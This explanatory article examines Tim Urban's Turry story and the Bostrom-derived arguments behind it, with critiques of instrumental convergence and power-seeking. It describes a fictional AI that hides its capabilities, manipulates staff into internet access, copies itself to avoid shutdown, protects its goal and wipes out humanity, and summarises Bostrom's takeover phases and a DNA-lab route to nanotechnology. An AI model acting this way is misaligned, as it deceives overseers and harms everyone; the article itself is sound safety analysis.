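# Turry, the handwriting robot that destroys humanity: Tim Urban's 2015 story about AI goals

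## What happens in the Turry story, and what is it meant to show?

Turry is a fictional machine that writes notes by hand, becomes far more intelligent than any person, kills everyone on Earth and goes on writing notes. The American blogger Tim Urban invented her for "The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction", the second of two essays he published in January 2015 on Wait But Why, a blog he co-founded. In the first, "The Road to Superintelligence" (January 22), Urban (2015) describes how software that does one narrow task might lead to machines that match people at everything, and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

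The story fills only a small part of the second essay, and much of what comes before it is hopeful. Urban first writes at length about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects superintelligence to cure disease and end aging. He then turns to the people who are afraid, and begins by rejecting the fear most readers get from films, that a machine will become intelligent, turn evil and take over. "None of the people warning us about AI are talking about this," he writes. He argues that evil is a human idea, and that expecting it of a machine is anthropomorphizing. He grants that an army could deliberately program a machine to kill, but says that experts don't spend their time on that either. He says it is easier to show what they do worry about with a little story.

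Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, went through both essays passage by passage in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He corrected many details but thanked Urban for making this point, adding that he was tired of clearing up the same confusion, even among AI scientists. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported on a later talk in which Urban again said that the robot does not become evil and that people may simply get in its way. This time he used a machine that makes paperclips, an older example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's.

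### The story as Robotica's staff see it

Robotica is a 15-person startup whose stated mission is to build AI tools that let people live more and work less. Its most exciting project is Turry, a simple AI system that uses an arm-like attachment to write on small cards. People are more likely to open marketing mail that seems to be written by a human, so companies would pay for a machine with convincing handwriting. Turry practices by writing one test note over and over: "We love our customers. ~Robotica". She prints the sentence and signs the company's name in cursive, so she practices both styles.

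Turry learns through an automatic loop. She writes a card, photographs it and checks the photo against thousands of handwriting samples that the engineers have uploaded. A card that looks enough like the samples gets the rating GOOD, any other card gets BAD, and each rating helps her improve. The engineers give her a single goal: "Write and test as many notes as you can", as fast as possible, and "continue to learn new ways to improve your accuracy and efficiency". The goal includes no number of notes at which she may stop, and it doesn't mention customers or anyone who might read the cards.

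Within a couple of weeks, Turry's handwriting starts to look believable. The engineers are more excited that she is getting better at improving herself. She has devised an algorithm that lets her scan her photos three times faster. The engineers had tried something new in her self-improvement code, and it is working better than anything in their earlier products. Turry can also answer spoken commands, so the staff upload some books and articles to teach her English, and soon they are chatting with her for fun.

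One day they ask her a routine question about what they could give her to help with her mission. She usually wants more handwriting samples or more memory, but this time she asks for a large and varied library of casual English, so that she can learn to write with the slang and loose grammar of real people. The room goes quiet, because the obvious way to supply it is to let her scan blogs, magazines and videos online. For safety, Robotica and every other AI company in the story forbid connecting any self-learning AI to the internet.

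The staff persuade themselves to let Turry go online for an hour. Competitors are racing to build the same product, and the staff reason that they can disconnect her whenever they like and that she is still far below human intelligence. They disconnect her after the hour, and nothing seems to have happened.

A month later, the engineers are at work when they smell something odd and start to cough. Within five minutes everyone in the office is dead, and by the end of the day so is everyone else in the world. Turry uses nanoassemblers, machines that build things out of individual atoms and molecules, to take apart large pieces of the Earth and turn them into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of herself. Within a year most life is gone, and mile-high stacks of paper cover what is left of the planet, with the test note on every sheet. She then builds space probes to make more notes on asteroids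 and other planets.

### The same events from Turry's side

Urban expects the reader to be baffled at this point. After some explanation, he retells the same weeks and reveals what Turry was planning. She was already superintelligent when she asked for casual English. She had worked out that people who suspected this would take precautions, so she "played dumb, and she played nice". She knew about the internet from the books and articles the engineers had given her. She wanted a connection and knew that some rule would forbid it, so she worded her request by predicting how the team would discuss it and what they would decide.

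Turry therefore needed less than her hour online to break into servers, power grids, banks and email systems, and to trick hundreds of people into unknowingly carrying out steps of her plan. She copied the vital parts of her code to cloud servers, so shutting her down at Robotica would no longer stop her. Over the next month, swarms of microscopic robots spread across the planet, then all released a toxic gas at once. Urban takes his names for the stages of this plan from Bostrom.

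In the first telling, Urban writes that Turry is far below human level and that there is "no danger at this stage", which reads as the narrator's statement of fact. The second telling shows that this was the staff's mistaken belief. They judged Turry by her conversation and her modest requests, and she chose both with their judgment in mind.

Urban thinks a firmer rule would not have saved them. Turry used the internet because it was the most efficient route, and if the staff had refused her access, she would have found another way to send out signals or keep herself powered. He compares hoping to unplug a superintelligence to a spider planning to starve a human by withholding the web it assumes humans need to catch food.

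### Why she does it

Urban's explanation depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve a final goal. In his simplified account of biology, people's final goal is to pass on their genes. To do that, they must stay alive, so they wear seat belts and take antibiotics, and they must attract a partner, so they get haircuts. Turry's final goal is to write and test as many notes as she can. Scanning her photos faster was an instrumental goal, and later so was getting rid of humanity.

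The argument starts with the claim that Turry's final goal stays the same however intelligent she becomes. Urban relies here on the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, not wisdom or kindness. A mind could be superb at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Urban's example is a spider made vastly smarter than a human, which would still be a spider at heart and wouldn't gain empathy or humor. He writes that "Humans get 'over' things, not computers," so expecting a superintelligent Turry to tire of her notes and look for something more meaningful is anthropomorphizing again.

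The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible. It doesn't cover whether a machine's goal might change as the machine becomes more intelligent. Bostrom argues separately that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still holds that goal in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from altering it. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal to win the trust of partners. The Turry story depends on both ideas, though Urban doesn't separate them.

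The people at Robotica could destroy Turry, dismantle her or rewrite her code, and any of these would mean fewer notes. A rewrite would be as bad for her present goal as destruction, since a Turry with a different goal would not write the notes either. So she has a reason to protect herself even though nobody gave her a wish to live, and the surest way to do that is to remove everyone who could interfere.

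Another reason for Turry to kill people is that their bodies are a convenient source of atoms. Once she can build anything from atoms, she needs only atoms, energy and space. Urban compares killing people to make solar panels with killing lettuce to make a salad. Even if she didn't target people, covering the planet's whole surface with solar panels to get more power would have much the same result for humanity.

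The argument applies to other goals too. In another of Urban's examples, a machine built to calculate digits of pi might turn the Earth into hard drives to store them. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because surviving, keeping their final goals intact and gaining resources help with almost any goal. The same reasoning explains the probes at the end of the story. Bostrom argues that once a machine can build a probe that copies itself, one successful launch would put a large part of the observable universe within reach, so even a superintelligence that wanted only slightly more resources would have reason to send one.

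The last step in the argument is that Turry has no moral code, because nobody wrote one for her. Humans also pursue instrumental goals, ruthlessly when only hair or bacteria are at stake, but their moral code restrains them when other people would get hurt. Urban calls Turry "indifferent". She hates people no more than someone getting a haircut hates their hair, and feels no more about killing them than a patient feels about killing bacteria with an antibiotic.

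Urban explains that Turry was harmless for so long because she had not yet gone through takeoff, the rise of an AI from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Following Bostrom, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Turry's was fast, and Urban doesn't describe it in either telling. Before it, the best she could do for her goal was to scan samples more quickly. Afterward she could plan over long periods, persuade, hack and invent new technology, all to produce the same notes.

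### Friendly and Unfriendly AI

Urban calls an AI Friendly if it has a good effect on humanity and Unfriendly if it has a bad one, regardless of its manner or personality. He first writes that Turry started out Friendly and at some point "turned Unfriendly". Later he takes this back, saying that she never switched and "just kept doing her thing" as she became more advanced.

Muehlhauser objected to the first version. He wrote that a Friendly AI, in the usual sense of the term, does not turn Unfriendly; an AI that ends up Unfriendly was Unfriendly all along and merely too weak to do harm. The definition matters for the story because if "Friendly" describes only the effects a system has had so far, then Robotica's staff were right about Turry for weeks, but they still didn't know how she would act once she had the power to act otherwise. Bostrom makes a similar point about a superintelligence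 whose only goal is to obtain digits of pi. It might behave well for as long as cooperation brought it more digits, and would stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying humanity.

Urban concludes that "almost any AI will default to Unfriendly AI" unless its makers design it with great care from the start. He means AI that becomes superintelligent. He thinks it is easy to build a narrow system that does no harm, but "hugely challenging, if not impossible" to build one that stays harmless as it becomes superintelligent. Urban assumes that such a machine would have a goal and pursue it single-mindedly, but Muehlhauser pointed out that most AI programs in 2015 did not work this way.

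Urban argues that a kinder goal than Robotica's could also end badly. His example is "Make people happy". A superintelligence with that goal finds that the most effective method is to stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains with electrodes. It then shuts down the rest of the brain for efficiency, leaving everyone in a happy vegetative state. If told to maximize human happiness, it might instead get rid of people and grow vats of blissful brain tissue.

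Urban credits the example to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where patching the goal does not help much either. According to a discussion of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom begins with a machine whose goal is to make us smile, so it paralyzes our faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

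In Urban's other examples, a machine told to keep us safe locks us in our homes, and one told to end hunger kills everybody who might get hungry. Teaching a machine a fixed moral code would avoid such disasters, but it would also bind people a thousand years from now to today's morals, as if we had to live by those of the Middle Ages. The best attempt he has found comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would have the machine act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Urban is "definitely not" excited to rest humanity's fate on a computer's interpretation of that sentence, but he thinks that enough careful people, given enough time, might find something that works.

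## What did Urban take from Nick Bostrom, and how widely was the story read?

Most of what Turry does to achieve its goal comes from a book that Bostrom published in 2014, and Urban's footnotes show which parts he used. The trivial goal of writing notes may well come from an example Bostrom published in 2003, the paperclip maximizer, which Turry closely resembles. It is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

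### The paperclip paper

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions paperclips in only two sentences. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other inventions, where Bostrom argues that artificial minds need not want what people want. One might be content to serve humanity and not want to free itself, while another might care only about something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

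The disaster comes three sections later, where Bostrom asks whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. He imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

Turry works in the same order, starting with the Earth and moving on to asteroids and other planets, and her makers mean well too. But Bostrom doesn't say how his machine gets from a programming mistake to control of the planet, or how anyone dies. Other parts of Turry's story appear elsewhere in the paper, including a rise to superintelligence that takes days rather than years, probes that copy themselves, and a machine on an isolated computer that persuades its handlers to release it.

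In the hopeful half of his post, Urban quotes a long passage from this paper to show that even a prominent worrier accepts much of what Kurzweil promises. In it, Bostrom says that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty and let people live indefinitely. The passage opens the paper's last section, and the paperclip factories are in the next paragraph. Urban doesn't quote them or include the paper in his reading list. He mentions paperclips only once in the post, long after the Turry story, as one of the things a superintelligence in charge of the world might do with the universe.

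The two writers also gave different advice. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology used in war. Urban's advice is to "take our time and be incredibly cautious", though he admits he wavers when he thinks about the possibility of not dying.

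### The takeover plan

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, spends part of chapter 6 on how a machine could take over the world, leaving aside for the moment why it would want to. He divides the takeover into four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence, and at first they do most of the work of improving it.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then makes it better at producing the next one, and its abilities soar.
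3. **Covert preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it may persuade the people guarding it to let it onto the internet.
4. **Overt implementation.** It no longer needs secrecy, and may begin by killing everyone who could oppose it.

Urban introduces Turry as a "seed project" and puts the robot through the same phases. He changes the last one slightly by starting his "overt operation phase" only after everyone is dead.

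Urban's footnotes are good evidence that he worked from this chapter. The story has no footnotes, but in his explanation of it he cites *Superintelligence* for the machine's "superpowers" and again for covert preparation, at e-book locations 2250 and 2301. In the printed book, the two subjects are only a couple of pages apart.

Bostrom says a machine has a superpower when it is far better at some strategically important task than everyone it has to deal with. He lists six superpowers, and Turry uses at least five.

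| Superpower | What Turry does with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Speeds up her own scanning, then becomes superintelligent |
| Strategizing | Plans humanity's extinction and predicts how the staff will discuss her request |
| Social manipulation | Gets her hour online and tricks hundreds of people into helping her |
| Hacking | Breaks into servers, power grids, banks and email |
| Technology research | Designs nanobots, nanoassemblers and space probes |
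| Economic productivity | No clear use: she breaks into banks, but Urban doesn't show her earning money |

To get Turry from the internet into the physical world, Urban borrows a plan that Bostrom had borrowed from Yudkowsky. The AI first learns enough about how proteins fold to design ones that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. Bostrom thinks a single accomplice would probably be enough. The proteins form a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces advanced nanotechnology. Urban reduces this to a clause about people who unwittingly deliver DNA strands to carefully chosen laboratories, where nanobots begin to build themselves.

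Urban's story matches Bostrom most closely in its description of the attack. Bostrom suggests that an AI could let a self-replicating weapon spread around the world at a concentration too low to detect. At a set time, tiny factories making nerve gas, or mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets, might emerge "simultaneously from every square meter of the globe". In Urban's story, the nanobots wait "on every square meter of the Earth", multiply until there are thousands on every square millimeter, and release their gas all at once.

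Earlier in the post, Urban had also described a similar attack without AI, in which a terrorist programs a few trillion nanobots to spread out unnoticed for a few weeks and then consume all life in 90 minutes. After the post appeared, Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term "gray goo" for nanobots that replicate out of control, emailed Urban about the scenario. He wrote that people love scare stories and that "this one belongs with the zombies". Urban added the comment to the post.

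Urban took Turry's goal and behavior from other chapters of *Superintelligence*. In chapter 7, Bostrom points out that a simple, meaningless goal is much easier to program than something like human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry would choose one as the quickest way of "getting the AI to work". Urban writes that companies racing each other probably give their early systems a simple goal, such as writing a note, to "get the AI to work", and expect to add safety later.

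Chapter 8 has a passage on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, which also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In it, a weak AI may decide to "play nice" and strike once it is strong. Urban's "she played nice" is almost the same phrase, but the humans in the two versions behave differently. Bostrom's careful researchers have years of evidence that smarter systems cause fewer accidents, and they test the new AI in a sealed environment, where the results are as good as they could be. Robotica's staff run no such test and break their own safety rule. Urban argues that more discipline wouldn't have saved everyone, but a reader could easily come away from his story thinking it would have. Bostrom's version is more troubling because good evidence misleads the researchers.

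Bostrom offered his takeover scenario as an illustration and warned readers not to fixate on its details, since a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human. He also mentioned less dramatic routes to power, such as hijacking political processes or subtly manipulating financial markets. Urban similarly insists near the start of his post that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, but Turry's story comes many pages later, when a reader may have forgotten the warning.

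### Was there a second model?

James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention* opens its first chapter with a superintelligent machine called the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3 percent more intelligent each time. Its makers have disconnected it from the internet and agreed on an unbreakable rule never to connect it to any network. To get out, the machine might pretend to have reverted to ordinary AI, in the hope that they will reconnect it to find out what went wrong. Once free, it might hide copies of itself in the cloud and, without ill will toward anyone, use nanotechnology to turn the world's matter into things it needs.

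Much of this sounds like Turry. The strict rule about networks and the copies hidden in the cloud as protection are closer to her story than anything in Bostrom's takeover scenario is. But Barrat's scientists know they have built a superintelligence and are delighted, whereas Robotica's staff have no idea. Barrat also doesn't give the Busy Child a particular job. There is no gas attack either. The molecular machines take people apart, or the heat they give off burns them to death.

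Urban recommends Barrat's book as the best overview of the subject, and cites it for a survey about when human-level AI would arrive, a joke about vampires and the remark that humans "get over" things. He doesn't cite it for the story, so the only evidence that it was a second model is the resemblance, which common sources could explain. Barrat quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper, which already had an isolated machine that talks its way out, and many of these ideas were circulating before either man wrote a book about them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes *Superintelligence* as an attempt to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought.

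### What Urban added

Bostrom's takeover scenario has no characters beyond research scientists and a seed AI with no name or job. Urban adds a small firm and a product that companies might buy. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* noted of Bostrom's paperclip machine that "any mundane product will do". The paperclip example had already reached the general press. Four months before Urban's post, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) opened with a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips". Bostrom deliberately made the paperclip goal arbitrary in his paper, whereas Urban gives Robotica a sound commercial reason to want thousands of practice notes, so the reader can see how sensible people would come to choose such a goal.

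Urban also turns a general worry about competition into a single bad decision. Bostrom and Barrat both write about races to build AI, Barrat through a fable in which a superintelligence held captive by mice offers to protect them from whatever the cats are building. In Urban's story, the staff use the race as an excuse to break a rule.

The test note is funny, and it also supports Urban's argument in a way that paperclips couldn't. Robotica wants Turry to fake a personal touch, and her notes reveal less about her as they become more convincing. By the end, she has covered a dead planet with notes declaring love for customers.

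Bostrom describes his phases in order, mostly from the machine's point of view. Urban's mystery makes for a better story, but it leaves out Bostrom's second phase. Bostrom thinks the speed of that phase matters a great deal, because a fast takeoff would probably put a single project so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

In a side note, Urban also imagines trillions of copies of Turry taking over the galaxy and eventually "the entire Hubble volume", a term Bostrom uses for the part of the universe theoretically within reach. Bostrom estimates that probes traveling at half the speed of light could get to about 6×10<sup>18</sup> stars. Urban, who had already written about why we see no sign of aliens, adds his own conclusion that if other civilizations tended to build machines like Turry, we should see their activity, so there are probably few such civilizations or none.

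### Who read it

On February 4, 2015, less than two weeks after the first essay came out, the blogger Jason Kottke (2015) recommended both essays in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, did the same. Its reviewer, Melody Guan (2015), called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson" in her review, *Wait But Why*.

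In May, between these two notices, Muehlhauser wrote that the posts were "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic" since Kurzweil's 2006 book. He knew the field well, but he was estimating and gave no figures. A reader named Rob Miles commented under his reply that Urban's piece got "much closer than almost anything I've seen targeting the same audience".

Some people were already studying Bostrom's takeover scenario in a weekly online reading group. *Superintelligence 8*, the group's November 2014 summary of chapter 6, described the same superpowers and phases in plain words, including an AI that "pretends to be nice". Urban presented much of the same material, with jokes, to people who might never have opened Bostrom's difficult book.

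All this is evidence that people read the essays, but it is much weaker evidence that Turry herself was influential. Neither Kottke nor Guan mentions her, and the passages Kottke quotes all come from the first essay, which she isn't in. Muehlhauser quotes several sentences about her, mainly to correct them. In the talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, Urban made the same point with Bostrom's paperclip machine instead of Turry. Showing that the story changed minds would require other evidence, such as a survey asking people where they first came across the idea that AI could be dangerous without being evil. Page views wouldn't be enough, because someone could visit for Kurzweil's promises and leave before reaching Turry's story.

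Elon Musk's interest is hard to interpret for a similar reason. He later worked with Urban on a post about SpaceX's plans for Mars, which Wait But Why now recommends at the end of the AI essay. By May 2015 Urban was writing a series about him. But Musk was worried about AI before he could have heard of Turry. In the AI essay, Urban quotes his remark that "we're summoning the demon" and mentions in a footnote that Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

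### Later stories of the same kind

*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, returns to the paperclips of Bostrom's original example. The player acts as the AI, starting by making paperclips one click at a time and ending by converting the universe into them. Urban doesn't reveal Turry's reasoning until after the killing, but the game has the player do the AI's reasoning throughout, and each new step looks like an obvious way to make more paperclips.

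In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes its own takeover story. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. Turry has no further use for people and kills them all within a day, whereas this AI first makes them depend on it. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they aren't predicting these particular events.

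The story's covert phase has held up better than its nanobots. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* lists features that MIRI's researchers consider relatively likely in any takeover scenario, starting with covert action. They argue that a superintelligence that was not yet sure of winning would avoid giving its developers any cause for concern.

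## Does the argument in the story hold?

Turry's story can end as it does only if all of these are true:

1. She has a single final goal, and no number of notes is enough to satisfy it.
2. Her goal stays the same as she becomes more intelligent.
3. Taking over the world is the best way to achieve it.
4. She becomes superintelligent quickly, and nobody notices.
5. She is then powerful enough to defeat everyone.

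Critics have attacked every item on the list, with varying success.

### A goal without a limit

Muehlhauser said that most AI programs in 2015 didn't pursue goals as Turry does. He gave the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which seemed to him to follow a long list of rules about how to answer different commands. But he also explained that goals would become more important, because they are more useful the more a machine has to do on its own. Nobody can write a rule for every combination of takeoff point, destination and wind, so the operator of a Predator drone gives it a destination and the drone works out the route.

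Unlike a drone, which can reach its destination, Turry can never finish her task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she will write 10 million notes if she obeys her makers, 10<sup>20</sup> if she tries to take over the world and succeeds, and none if she tries and fails. An attempt with probability *p* of success then yields an average of *p* × 10<sup>20</sup> notes. This is more than 10 million whenever *p* is above 10<sup>-13</sup>, or 1 in 10 trillion, so if she maximizes the expected number of notes, she would try at almost any odds.

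The answer changes a great deal with the goal:

| What Turry values | Obeying | Successful takeover | Failed takeover | She attempts takeover if her chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every note equally | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 0 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Every tenfold increase in notes equally | 7 | 20 | 0 | 35% |
| "Write 10,000 good notes, then stop" | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |

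In the last row, I assume that obeying achieves the goal 99.9% of the time, so takeover pays only if it is surer still.

 A limit on the number of notes therefore looks like an easy fix.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that limiting a machine's goal isn't enough to make it safe. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted. If it had no other goal, it would have no reason to stop checking, and more sensors and computers would always make it slightly surer. If Turry were told to write 10,000 notes, she could write them obediently and then try to seize resources to recheck them. A failed attempt would no longer stop her from finishing the notes, so she wouldn't need 99.9% odds of success before trying. Her makers could try to prevent this by giving the instruction to stop as much weight as the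 notes, but they would have to foresee the problem.

### Wouldn't she know what her makers meant?

Robotica's staff didn't want a dead planet covered in paper, and a superintelligence would surely know that. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made this objection to similar scenarios, such as a machine that maximizes human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that they are incoherent. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague and it has to cut its calculations short, so it would have to take its programmers seriously if they told it the drip was a mistake. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care," and Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could say that. He expected it to redesign itself to take more context into account, and so become safe.

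But Turry could give that reply without contradicting herself. To predict her makers, she needs to know what they want, and she uses that knowledge when she words her request for casual English. Nothing in her goal gives her a reason to want the same things. She can also admit that she might be wrong about how to get more notes without doubting that she wants them.

Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes at length, thinks critics imagine a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. Programmers could instead write code that makes the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky likes the idea, but warns that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check first would do that without checking. The answer depends on whether the machine must get permission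 before it acts or is only rewarded for approval, which would give it a reason to manipulate the programmers into approving.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more recent version of the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He describes asking the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect every living human with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a system trained on human writing can recognize the unstated limits of an instruction, but weaker evidence about what such a system would do with real power, because Turry would have given the same answer while she was pretending to be cooperative.

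### Would she keep the goal?

Loosemore expects a badly designed machine to repair its goals, while Urban, following Bostrom, expects it to protect them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Their timing problem is that Turry could drop her goal without being irrational at any point. While she has the goal, she can do everything it requires, and once she has dropped it, she can't be failing to pursue a goal she has.

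A defender of Bostrom can reply that Turry still wants notes when she decides whether to allow the change, so she will refuse if she always chooses the option with the highest expected number of notes. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also finds that agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias toward preserving them, though he doubts most of Bostrom's other claims about what such agents would do.

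Turry might lose her goal by accident, because she starts rewriting her code before she is superintelligent, when she may not know how to keep the goal intact. Muehlhauser described MIRI as still trying to work out how an AI could keep humane values while it "rewrote its own code a hundred times". If experts find this hard, an early Turry might too. But an accidental new goal would be unlikely to protect people, so this possibility makes the stacks of paper less likely without making humanity much safer.

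### Is takeover the best means?

The argument is fairly simple for Turry's own goal. She could write more notes with more matter and energy, people could stop her, and she places no value on their lives. Urban's wider claim, that almost any AI will end up Unfriendly by default, needs much more support, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since 2008.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI would resist being turned off, copy itself and acquire resources unless its makers took special precautions. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

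Both men argued informally. Bostrom argued that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents would probably pursue them. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

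In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, across the different rewards it might turn out to want. In the notation Thorstad uses to explain their work:

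Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best plan starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E is the average over possible rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three other permanent states. If the four states all have different values, shutdown is the best state in only a quarter of the possible rankings, so in the other three quarters the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. Under most ways of shuffling the rewards, the best plan keeps open options that shutdown would remove.

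They only conjectured that an agent would take resources from people, and they did not show that training an AI resembles shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad illustrates the second point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shufflings of his values would favor a crime. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

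He also imagines Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorems imply that most agents will tend to go there, so engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could object that a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same. But then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on it. I find this a persuasive criticism of the theorems, though it doesn't show that real agents would accept shutdown.

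Gallow starts from random desires as well, and asks which choices an ideally rational agent would be more likely to make. Besides the bias toward keeping its desires, he finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

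The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other, and more. He proves that, under this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and he also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent content with nearly any outcome wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about the few it likes.

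Near-absolute power would suit both of them. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. This describes Turry after her takeoff, but not a machine in a world full of rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for total control.

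Even then, an agent that wants power may also want other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Turry has no such concern, and her makers never tried to give her any. Urban's story is a fair warning about machines with one unlimited goal and no regard for people, but it doesn't show that most machines would be like that.

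### Could it happen quickly, with nobody noticing?

Urban's own evidence doesn't favor a takeoff as fast as Turry's, which takes only weeks. In a survey of AI experts that he reports on Wait But Why, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. Muehlhauser pointed out that a very fast transition was a minority view. He also noted that a machine can't learn everything by thinking faster, because it sometimes has to wait for things to happen in the world, and even a one-second experiment is slow for a fast computer.

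If the takeoff lasted years, Robotica's staff would have many more chances to notice that Turry was hiding something, and other companies would have time to build machines that could compete with her. The staff still might not be able to repair her. Muehlhauser suspected that most early designs for human-level AI couldn't be made reliably safe, whatever goals their makers gave them. He imagined a security expert with three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert says it can't be done because Microsoft never designed Windows for that. He succeeds only by starting from a different system that others have spent decades making secure. In 2017 Muehlhauser added a note that this view is contentious and that some people who have thought about it for a long time are more optimistic.

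### Does intelligence bring that much power?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he noted that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence's relation to us to be like our relation to mice. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant is much more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

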